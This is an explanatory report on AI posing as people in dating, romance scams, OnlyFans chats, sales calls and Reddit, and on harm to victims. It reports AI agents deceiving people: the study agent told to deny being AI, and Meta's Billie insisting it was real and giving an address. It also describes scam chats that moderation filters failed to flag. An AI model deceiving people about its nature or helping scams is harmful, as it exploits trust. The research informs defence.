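Match, Hinge and Bumble prohibit only AI-manipulated photographs, not AI-written messages, according to The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages*, from July 2026. The rules therefore don't protect users who judge a match by wit rather than looks. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, admitted that the company had not focused on the issue enough, but said it could do little about coaching that users get outside its apps. Hinge's chief executive, Jackie Jantos, did not want to be "overly prescriptive".

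A ban would be difficult to enforce. Software for detecting AI text is unreliable, and The Next Web found no dating app that used it. Some of Ante's interviewees tried to detect AI text themselves by planting a typo or a bit of slang to see whether the match would mirror it, and one found this as exhausting as being a forensic linguist. When a woman in Virginia confronted her Hinge match about an odd phrase, he admitted to using Claude.

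The companies also offer AI help themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that by mid-2025 Tinder had a chatbot that wrote messages to potential matches, among other tasks, while Hinge's then chief executive, Justin McLeod, wanted to limit AI to coaching. Hinge has since added AI-powered conversation starters. PsyPost reports that Grindr hopes to have an AI wingman running by 2027, and that Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, has imagined AI "concierges" that date one another to find out which users are compatible. A general ban on AI-written messages would also apply to some of these products.

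A dating company can record when a user sends a line that its own software suggested, so it could tell the recipient without having to detect AI-written text. It has no such record when a user pastes in text from ChatGPT.

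## How well can an AI do the trust-building in a romance scam?

The studio behind the fake dating apps charged users to chat. In romance-baiting, a swindler chats for free, posing as a friend or lover for weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The scam is commonly called pig butchering, after the fattening of an animal before slaughter, but many researchers avoid the name because it likens victims to pigs. If Tessa had been part of such a scheme, Graham would never have bought a message credit, and at some point she would have mentioned how well her investments were doing.

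### Hook, line and sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gilad Gressel of the Indian university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and colleagues, divides a romance scam into three stages: the hook, the line and the sinker.

In the hook, workers send many opening messages, such as a text that seems meant for someone else or a greeting from a dating profile. In the first few conversations, they learn the target's age, job, family situation, daily schedule and experience with investing. They drop people who have little money, seldom answer or keep doubting them. They ask the rest to move to an encrypted messaging app, where a dating site's moderators cannot see the conversation.

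The middle stage of the scam, called the line, takes weeks or months. The worker writes to the victim every day, learns their routine and shares an invented past. One survivor of a compound in Myanmar had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose that industry because few men would ask about it and because it made the character seem not to need their money. The worker brings up investment gradually, as advice from someone who has done well.

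In the sinker stage, senior staff take over. They lead the victim to a fake trading platform, show early profits and often allow a real withdrawal, then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the staff invent fees or "system errors". Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

One worker described persuading victims that they could have a family together, then passing the account to another team without learning how that team took the money. So even without AI, the victim may have fallen in love with a character that several people play.

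The line, the trust-building stage of the scam, suits a language model because it consists almost entirely of friendly text. Workers already follow written playbooks, and a model can do the same in many languages and conversations at once. Little in this stage looks like fraud. To test whether moderation tools would detect it, Gressel's team had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and the line, and ran them through three widely used tools. None of the tools correctly detected any of the conversations. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and those for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, also for the wrong reasons, in one case classing the sentence "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The failure of OpenAI's and Google's tools is unsurprising because they were built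 mainly to catch abusive language, but Llama Guard could detect fraud when the messages contained threats or demands for money.

### Inside the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had held low-level jobs, and traffickers had forced most of this group into the work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims, whom they found through a Chinese support group. They took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews, to keep the interviewees safe.

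The paper's most quoted figure, that 87% of scam labor goes into the hook and the line, comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers mapped it using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. Other operations may divide the work differently. There is broader evidence for the handover to senior staff, which 127 of the 145 insiders described.

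From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, adjust the tone of a draft, and write replies after pasting in the victim's messages. One who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Greater automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once, was much rarer. Nobody described a model running the whole middle stage alone.

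These operations therefore used AI throughout, but as an assistant. A typical victim was writing to a person who read the messages and sent replies that ChatGPT had translated or drafted. The victim was in a similar position to someone whose date is chatfishing, except that the sender had no sincere feeling to express.

Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model. The compounds also make money by ransoming workers, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). One insider's family had paid $40,000 to get the insider out of Myanmar. The lack of full automation in the interviews therefore doesn't show that models were bad at the work.

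### A week with two partners

In early 2025, Gressel's team tested how well a model could build trust in a romance scam. They enrolled 32 volunteers from one university community and its networks. Ten withdrew, and the analysis covered the other 22 (14 women and 8 men, from 12 countries).

The volunteers believed they were helping to study how people form relationships online. Each messaged two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, for seven days. The researchers presented both partners as people, but one was an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025. The other was a person from the university who took part as a work duty after six hours of training. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks. They could send only text, and the conversations remained platonic.

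On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platform. The volunteers then rated both partners on several trust scales, still believing both were human.

The AI's average trust score was 3.78 out of 5, against 3.31 for the human partners (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 7 of every 1,000 such studies. The AI's clearest advantage was in emotional trust, or whether someone feels able to confide in a partner (p = 0.004). Getting people to confide is the main purpose of the trust-building stage. The AI also scored higher on felt connection (p = 0.020). Its leads were smaller on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and on a scale of trust in online exchanges (p = 0.085), and neither met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical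 significance.

The AI also persuaded more people to install its app than the human did, 46% against 18%, or about 10 volunteers against 4. The paper calls this difference significant but gives no p-value. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people agreed to only one, which the paper doesn't report. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If at least one of them refused the AI's app, that figure rises to at least 7%.

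Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it a very good listener that made them feel understood, and another described its company as "almost addictive".

### An uneven comparison

These results don't show that an AI is better than a professional scammer. Six hours of training didn't make the human partner an expert in romance scams, though Greenberg's article describes them as one. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and are desperate to succeed because their bosses punish them for missing targets. The researchers also don't report how many people played the human partner. If there were only a few, one dull writer could have widened the gap considerably.

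The AI could also reply whenever a volunteer wrote, while the humans it was compared with had other things to do. This may account for much of the difference in message counts, and perhaps some of the difference in trust. It weakens the claim that the AI was better company more than the claim that it would be useful to a criminal, because constant availability is one of the reasons for a syndicate to use a model.

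The two requests also differed. According to Greenberg, the human asked the volunteer to play a video game, while the AI asked for help trying out an app it said it had coded. Different requests may have been needed because using the same app twice might have made volunteers suspicious. But testing a friend's work is a personal favour, and some people with no interest in a game would test an app for anyone they liked. The difference between the requests may therefore partly explain the compliance gap.

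Both partners were also easier to trust because they introduced themselves as part of the study team, and a volunteer might reasonably assume that nobody on a university study would send them a harmful app. This makes 46% a poor guide to how many strangers would install an app, and an even poorer guide to how many would hand over their savings. It doesn't explain the gap between the two partners, because it affected both.

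The volunteers also had instructions to keep talking. In a real scam, many targets stop replying within the first few messages, and this study couldn't measure whether an AI would keep them replying. The paper attributes the ten withdrawals to reasons such as lack of time or interest. If some of them had lost interest in their partners, the remaining 22 would be the ones who enjoyed the conversations most.

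The researchers argue that typical victims may be in greater danger than their volunteers, who probably knew more about technology. This is plausible but untested. In the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them.

Regardless of how it compared with the human partners, a model from early 2025 kept up a friendship for a week with people who had no warning, and almost none of them realised it was an AI. A syndicate only needs a model that is good enough and costs less than the people it would replace, even if its best workers are better.

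### Obvious afterwards

After collecting the trust ratings, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked them to say which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. But according to Greenberg, only one had worked it out unaided during the week.

Several others had briefly wondered whether their partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer. The AI, which the researchers had told to deny being one, replied that it was typing between work projects, and she believed it. After learning the truth, she wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." When the AI forgot volunteers' names or introduced itself a second time, they accepted its apology for being forgetful.

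The researchers consider hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was, the most plausible explanation for the 20 correct answers. On this account, the volunteers went back over oddities they had excused and now saw them as clear signs of a machine. Gressel told Greenberg that everything seems obvious to scam victims, too, once they know.

Hindsight bias explains why the answer would feel obvious, but it doesn't fully explain why the answer was right, since volunteers could have felt they had known all along about either partner. They must also have picked up real evidence during the week. They may have failed to use it because they were answering a different question. Before the reveal, a volunteer who noticed something odd had to consider whether a supposed human in a study about human relationships might be software. That seemed unlikely,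 so forgetfulness or a busy day was a better explanation. After the reveal, the volunteer knew that one partner was an AI and only had to decide which of the two seemed more like one.

To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask volunteers during the week how likely each partner was to be human, but asking would have raised the suspicion they wanted to avoid. For the same reason, when people later say they suspected all along, that is weak evidence of what they thought at the time. Graham might look back at the postponed video calls and feel that he should have known, but the experiment suggests that clues can be obvious in hindsight even to someone who was not careless.

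In Turing tests of at most five minutes, interrogators who knew that one witness was a machine still picked GPT-4.5 as the human in most games. In this study, after a week of conversation, nearly everyone could tell the AI from the person once they had a reason to compare them. Longer contact may therefore give people much better evidence than the short games suggested, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of human partner.

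The experiment provides less evidence about how volunteers felt when they learned about the AI. The final survey asked how strongly they agreed that they were surprised, and that knowing about the AI would have changed their responses. The paper includes both questions but not the answers. The available evidence is a handful of comments and Gressel's recollection, in Greenberg's article, that some people were "just blown away". The researchers monitored the chats for distress and found none, but at that point the volunteers still thought both their partners were human. The paper reports no later survey, so it can't show whether anyone missed the AI or felt foolish a week afterwards.

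### What syndicates do with AI now

Since February 2025, AI companies have published several cases of romance scammers using their models. In most of these cases, the AI still assists human writers. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. By October 2025, OpenAI had banned more such accounts, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that criminals were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

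Scammers can also buy this help ready-made. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that offered several AI models for romance scams and had more than 10,000 users a month. It advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. These users were the bot's customers, not their victims, and Anthropic did not say how many people they wrote to.

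One operation automated more of the process. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a network probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where some replies were automated and others came from human operators using ChatGPT. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI estimated that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence came mainly from the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify.

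This case has the same handover that Gressel's insiders described, and most of the automation comes before it. But the receptionist was guiding customers towards other women rather than courting them for months. The case shows that criminals will let a chatbot talk to targets, but not that they trust one to run the whole scam.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that syndicates still rely on people. OpenAI banned another Cambodian network whose members held long romantic conversations under false identities. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the network also used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs, promising flights, meals and work permits, and that it kept records of workers' debts. A business that had replaced its writers with software would have little reason to recruit more. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan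 and colleagues, 2026), which extends the insider interviews to 2026, still describes ChatGPT as a tool for translation, tone and drafting replies.

The Chinese dating-app studio had automated far more than any of these networks, perhaps because it paid its workers by the message and could save money on every reply Claude wrote. A compound that holds its workers in debt saves much less by automating replies.

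These cases come from companies that can see only how people use their own models, so their reports would miss a syndicate running a freely downloadable model on its own computers. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam messages that people had posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the target to reply. ChatGPT became widely available in the same period, but the researchers could not tell which messages an AI had written.

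Anthropic told Greenberg that the experiment used an old model and that it now tests each new model for romance scams before release. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of the simulated conversations in that test. Gressel's team replied that the test probably included the request for money, whereas their experiment covered the friendly weeks before that request. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, expects syndicates to exploit this by having a model build the trust and a person ask for the investment.

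Such a change could reduce the demand for trafficked workers. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, says it could also make the fraud harder to find. Investigators can see a compound that houses and feeds hundreds of people, but a few operators with a model could work from an apartment.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $929 million in US losses to confidence and romance fraud in 2025. That figure includes losses with no investment involved, such as those of people who sent money to an invented fiancé for a hospital bill. It may leave out many victims of romance-baiting, who lose their money in what looks like an investment, because IC3 counts investment fraud separately. Investment fraud losses were $8.6 billion. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion, according to FOX 29's *Crypto fraud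 tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*. Some of those victims had fallen in love with their supposed adviser and others had only seen an advertisement, so neither category gives a total for romance-baiting.

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 in 2025 with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That sum is close to the romance figure only by coincidence. It covers many kinds of fraud, including romance scams, fake job offers and forged business emails, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

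The count includes complaints that reported AI-related information, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It therefore depends heavily on what victims notice. A victim who sees a face flicker on a video call may mention AI in a complaint, but one who received three months of affectionate messages that ChatGPT drafted will probably report a human swindler, if they file a complaint at all.

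## Where else do people grow close to an AI they take for a person?

Graham joined a dating app to find a partner. People who are not looking for one can also come to trust an AI they take for a person. This can happen after they subscribe to a performer's page, answer a sales call or reply to a message on Facebook.

### Paying to talk to a creator

On OnlyFans, subscribers pay performers, called creators, for pictures, videos and conversation, much of it pornographic. The site invites fans to "direct message with this user" and promises "authentic relationships", so a subscriber has good reason to believe that the woman in the photographs reads his messages. Popular creators cannot answer everyone, so many hire management agencies, whose paid writers, known as chatters, pretend to be them.

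AI was already doing part of this work in 2024. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024) describes NEO Agency, a US company that managed about 70 creators, perhaps half of whom used its chatbot, FlirtFlow. The agency's chief executive, Luc Jaris, said FlirtFlow could write and send messages without human help and without OnlyFans noticing. It began with small talk, to find out where a subscriber came from, why he hated his boss and what his dog was called. Tessa's first question to Graham was also about his dog. Jaris said FlirtFlow needed such details to connect with a man and get money out of him.

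An Australian company, Botly, charged $15 a month for software that drafted replies, which a creator or chatter then edited or sent. Subscribers could be wrong about both who sent a message and who wrote it. Botly reported that its software was used in more than 100,000 chats a month, but this doesn't show how many subscribers believed they were talking to the creator.

OnlyFans takes a fifth of what creators earn, so the site, the creator and her agency all make money from longer and warmer conversations. Jaris said FlirtFlow worked best on accounts so busy that even 14 chatters might be too few. It was more likely to make a small group of fans suspicious if they were used to personal attention, and human chatters still did better with specialised sexual tastes. These are a seller's claims about 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's. VICE's *OnlyFans Models Are Using AI Chatbots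 to Talk Dirty for Them* also describes AI tools replacing low-paid chatters abroad.

### How subscribers found out

Most of what is known about how OnlyFans subscribers find out that a creator isn't writing her own messages comes from lawsuits about human chatters. Two subscribers, M. Brunner and J. Fry, sued the company in 2025. Nobody had told them who was writing. According to VICE, they realised how many other subscribers each creator had to answer and concluded that she could not be writing all the messages herself. They could not tell from this whether a chatter or an AI had replied.

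In their complaint, quoted by 404 Media, the men accused OnlyFans of enriching itself while taking part in the deception of its customers. No court has ruled on that accusation. The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England* reports that a federal court in Illinois upheld a clause in the site's terms that sends such disputes to England. OnlyFans says that creators may hire anyone to manage their accounts and that chatters do not work for the site.

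A similar case in California went further. The subscribers alleged that agencies gave chatters telemarketer-style scripts and software that let a whole team share one creator's account. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the claims but allowed the subscribers to revise them, according to *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025). Tushnet's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) summarises the judge's May 2026 ruling on the revised claims.

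The fraud claim against OnlyFans failed because the company had disclosed that third parties might be involved. The contract claim failed partly because the promise of direct messages was on the subscription page, not in the terms of service, which state that they are the entire agreement. But the court agreed with the subscribers that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users write, does not cover OnlyFans' own promises of authentic connection.

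One claim against the agencies survived, under a law that forbids video services to reveal what a customer has watched. The subscribers said they had shared their full names and photographs of their faces in the chats, and that the agencies let chatters see these along with each man's requests and viewing history. The claim is about that disclosure rather than about who wrote the replies. An agency that replaced its chatters with software might try to avoid such a claim by arguing that the law covers only disclosure to a "person", but the company that ran the software might count as one. Eric Goldman's blog predicts many more lawsuits from people who expected a human and got an undisclosed AI.

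### What the platforms allow

Reuters reported that in 2024 OnlyFans' terms barred creators from using an AI chatbot to write chats or direct messages. Botly's founder argued that his software complied because a human still had to press send. According to the KQED podcast *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, by 2026 the site allowed AI tools for managing messages but banned entirely AI-generated personas. If both accounts are right, OnlyFans has relaxed the rule that mattered most to subscribers who wanted to talk to the creator.

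The site does require labels. Its terms of May 2026, which ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026) reproduces, require creators to caption AI-generated content with a tag such as #ai. This works for a photograph, but a private message normally has no caption. The terms also hold creators legally responsible for their content even when someone else helps run the account, ConductAtlas notes. A smaller competitor has a clearer rule. Creators there may post AI-made pictures of themselves but must write their own messages, according to Hidden's *Can I post AI-generated content?*

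Some creators sell AI conversation openly. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the OnlyFans performer Lily Phillips launched an "AI twin" of herself that offers chats, pictures, videos and live camera calls for $9.99. It is not clear that customers will pay as much for an AI's company as they would for the creator's own.

### What concealment is worth on a sales call

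The clearest measurement of what a business gains by hiding an AI comes from telephone sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, analysed a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The company randomly assigned each customer a sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot. Both followed a tightly structured conversation. Some customers who got the chatbot were told what it was at the start, some were told later, and others were not told at all.

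When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The company could have been honest and still made about 20 sales for every 25 made by an inexperienced worker, without paying wages, but it would have given up about four-fifths of what the chatbot could earn.

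Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as when customers thought it was a person. Some were brash and rude, according to Temple University's *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. Much of the chatbot's success therefore depended on customers believing it was a person, so even a business with nothing else to hide has a reason not to tell them otherwise.

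The incentive could be stronger for a coaching or support service, because customers pay it partly for someone's concern. This is an inference from the sales experiment, in which people took a single call about a financial product and had no time to grow attached. The experiment's chatbots also predate today's language models. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure, so the penalty may have shrunk as people have become more familiar with AI.

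*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a later experiment, in which a Chinese freight platform used a chatbot dispatcher to call 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond, a much smaller drop than in the earlier result. The two findings do not straightforwardly contradict each other, because responding to a call is a smaller commitment than buying a financial product. The drivers also had a practical reason to listen, since a load of freight pays the same whoever offers it.

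The researchers also had the chatbot dispatcher use filler words and interjections such as "um" and "oh." Drivers became 5.6% more likely to respond, conversations lasted 24.9% longer, and drivers were 10.1% more likely to show interest in accepting an order. Drivers also told the more humanlike chatbot more about themselves. Results improved even when the chatbot had disclosed what it was. A company can therefore regain some of the engagement it loses through disclosure by making its chatbot sound more like a person. The platform has adopted the design.

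### Big sis Billie

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger that he took for a woman in New York. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case from interviews and the chat transcript.

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had lately been so confused that his wife had booked a dementia screening. His first message to Billie was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot's replies after that were flirtatious. At first he addressed Billie as a sister. When the chatbot said its love was more than sisterly, he suggested that they meet before going any further. It then proposed a visit and gave him a New York address and a door code. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and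 I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. On the evening of 25 March, while hurrying to catch a train, he fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had put a line at the top of the conversation stating that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the name, while a blue check mark beside the profile picture, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, suggested that Billie was a real person. Wongbandue never learned that Billie was a chatbot. His daughter immediately recognised it as one when the family opened his phone the day after his fall.

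The conversation ran to only about a thousand words, far fewer than Graham and Tessa exchanged, but it was long enough for Wongbandue to act on the belief that a woman was waiting for him. This is one of the best-documented cases of a concealed AI partner because the transcript preserves both his questions and the false answers. We can't tell from the transcript whether the truth would have kept him at home, though his daughter thinks it probably would have. His confusion may explain why the labels had so little effect on him, so it is risky to draw conclusions about other users from his case.

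Current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on keeping people on its services. The rules ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children but left the provisions for adults unchanged. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan, so its invitation to Wongbandue was not an isolated case.

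### Invented lives on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, many with invented personal histories. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, another a counsellor for abuse victims, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to estimate the other person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument to them.

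Members who answered these comments believed they were hearing from people with first-hand experience. Forum members award a mark to any comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones, and no member had said they suspected that AI might be writing comments.

The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it afterward. The moderators informed members in April 2025 and complained to the university, whose ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, and the university promised stricter review of such studies.

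The experiment studied persuasion, though it is often mentioned alongside concealed companions. People exchanged only a comment or two with an account, so it provides no evidence about attachment. It does show that an AI's invented past can go unchallenged even among people who have come to find fault with what others write. A member who described a real assault in reply to the supposed survivor would have unknowingly confided in a machine.

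### Followers of women who do not exist

Wongbandue and the forum members received replies, but many people also feel close to a singer or newsreader who has never heard of them. Psychologists call this one-sided attachment parasocial. People can also form it with AI influencers, which are invented people with their own social media accounts.

Jessica Foster, an AI-generated blonde American soldier, gained more than a million Instagram followers within four months. She appeared in pictures with Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026) reports that the US Army could find no record of her and that her uniforms suggested the rank of staff sergeant in one place and one-star general in another. Her posts drew more than 100,000 comments. One user asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?", evidently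 believing she was a real person.

Not all of Foster's million followers were deceived. Some commenters pointed out that AI had made the pictures, and others may have enjoyed the account without caring. Even those who believed Foster was real may have felt no more than passing admiration. The comments are good evidence that some people thought she was real, but they give little indication of how deeply anyone was attached.

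Foster's Instagram page led visitors to a subscription page, where the account's owner could make money from them. Ten such accounts, including Foster's, together had nearly three million followers and did not disclose that they were AI, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. OnlyFans told Silverman and Mantzarlis that it had checked the identity of the creator who owned Foster's account there, and the account's photographs appeared to show a real woman who hid her face. A subscriber who believed in Foster would thus have been paying a real woman, but the woman he had admired on Instagram was AI-generated. OnlyFans later removed the account for breaking its rules, and Foster moved to Fanvue, a competitor that allows AI models and labels them. Her profile there promised, with a winking emoji, to reply to every message from someone who was "not a robot".

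Foster's original Instagram account has since come down and others have replaced it, according to NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier*. Some newer accounts attract followers with comedy. In the autumn of 2026, an AI-generated comedian called Tiffany Sloane gained 360,000 followers in three weeks and linked to what looked like a real woman's OnlyFans page. *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions* (Torpey, 2026) describes how AI-generated performers on such accounts deliver working comedians' material. Landymore (2026) reports in *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* that a cofounder of the gay dating app Goose left in August after a scandal over the app's AI-generated influencers.

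The invented woman may also be a generated face on a real woman's body. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* found hundreds of AI influencers on Instagram whose makers had put generated faces on stolen videos of models and adult performers. Several women are now suing men who they say built AI porn influencers from their Instagram feeds, according to Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026). A follower who learns only that such an influencer is an AI still doesn't know about the woman in the original footage, who gained nothing from his attention.

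### When the influencer writes back

A follower's attachment to an influencer stops being one-sided once the influencer replies personally, and AI makes such replies easy to produce. Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, warns that personalised replies and voice notes have made it harder to tell whether the flirtatious accounts that advertise OnlyFans pages are human. Conversely, Fortune (2024) reported that the makers of AI influencers on Fanvue chatted with paying subscribers themselves in 2024, so a subscriber messaging the AI-generated woman in the pictures could be talking to a human.

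A 22-year-old medical student in India, who calls himself Sam, told KQED that he invented Emily Hart, a Trump-supporting nurse. Her Instagram account carried no AI label. It received 100 to 300 messages a day, and Sam ignored most of them. On Fanvue, where subscribers paid to write to her, he made sure everyone got an answer. He could have the site's software generate replies from earlier chats. He earned a few thousand dollars within days, including tips of $10 or $20 that subscribers sent just for a response.

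The paying subscribers were the ones who confided in Emily. Ej Dickson reported in *WIRED* that they wrote about their loneliness, their unhappy marriages and the death of a parent. Some asked whether she was real or an AI and then described their day. Sam found these messages harder to bear than the sexual ones, because he could no longer think of his customers as a faceless crowd of gullible men.

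Sam says he told paying subscribers that Emily was artificial. By his account, two or three replied that they had already guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump, and many others felt the same. Dickson believes that most such men do not care whether the woman is real. Sam's account is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because he has an obvious reason to say his customers knew, and a man who felt humiliated might have cancelled his subscription without writing to explain. Dickson also thinks Sam felt guilty about deceiving the men who confided in Emily, which is hard to reconcile with all of them having known.

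## How do people react when they find out?

No known study has examined people who unknowingly grew close to an AI partner in ordinary life and later learned the truth. The direct evidence is a handful of first-person accounts, mostly from people whose date was a real person who had used ChatGPT. There is much more research on victims of human romance fraud, who also loved someone who did not exist. But researchers have rarely followed these victims over time, so how long the distress lasts is largely unknown.

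### First-hand accounts

Few users of the dating apps that ran on Claude are known to have spoken publicly. CNA's report takes its headline from the remark "They did actually feel real", which describes how convincing the profiles were but reveals little about how it felt to learn the truth. The volunteers in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* learned that a friend they had talked to for a week was an AI, but the paper reports little about how they felt.

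Accounts of chatfishing are more detailed. In two of them, women inferred from clues that a man had used AI to write to them. Mara told Dazed that she had thought little of a man's impersonal message until a friend mentioned that someone else had stopped texting him because he used ChatGPT for even basic replies. When Mara reread the message weeks after receiving it, she noticed the long dashes and the suddenly perfect grammar. To her, this explained why his words had not matched his actions. Newser's *How AI-Flavored Flirting Is Changing Online Dating* summarises the story of Rachel, a 36-year-old business owner who felt a real connection with a match. In person he seemed nothing like his messages, and she suspected that she had been "ChatGPT-ed into bed".

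Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter, always knew that she was talking to ChatGPT, but it twice falsely led her to expect a human soulmate, who never appeared (Bond, 2026, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*). When she confronted the chatbot, it said that it had broken her heart. Small was hurt and angry, and reread their conversations to work out why this had happened.

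### Interviews with romance-fraud victims

The closest substitute for a study of people discovering that a partner was an AI is a study of romance scams that predates modern chatbots. For *The Online dating romance scam*, Whitty and Buchanan (2015) interviewed 14 women and 6 men aged 38 to 71, nearly all living in Britain, whose false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money, at first because they could not raise the sum the scammer wanted. The interviews took three to five hours and covered earlier relationships, the scam and its effects. The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes.

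An interview study of romance scam victims is best known for describing a "double hit", in which victims lose both their money and a relationship that mattered to them. Most interviewees, including those who had lost no money, found the loss of the relationship devastating. Most felt depressed, and a few had considered suicide. Some were still traumatised three years later.

The paper is less clear about whether losing the relationship or losing the money was worse. Its abstract states that the relationship was the greater loss for most victims, but its results section states this only for "some". Whitty and Buchanan warn against counting responses in so small a sample, so their remark that how badly victims were affected did not correlate with how much money they lost is an impression from interviews, not a statistical result.

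The sample also left out people who were not much bothered by the deception. Participants came through the police or volunteered after an earlier survey, and the four who had lost no money took part because they felt victimised. All 20 described harm, as expected from such a sample, so the study shows what the harm can be like but not how common it is. Some of the harm also has no parallel on a dating app. Post-traumatic stress was most evident in three women whom the swindlers had lured to Ghana, where armed men held them for several days.

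### Depression and suicide in larger studies

*Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (Bai, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how adults fare after fraud. A survey of 4,425 people in Madrid found poorer mental health among victims of financial fraud, regardless of how much they had lost. Among 15,322 middle-aged and older people in China, fraud victims had more symptoms of depression. A comparison of 77 crime victims found that fraud caused about as much psychological harm as violent crime.

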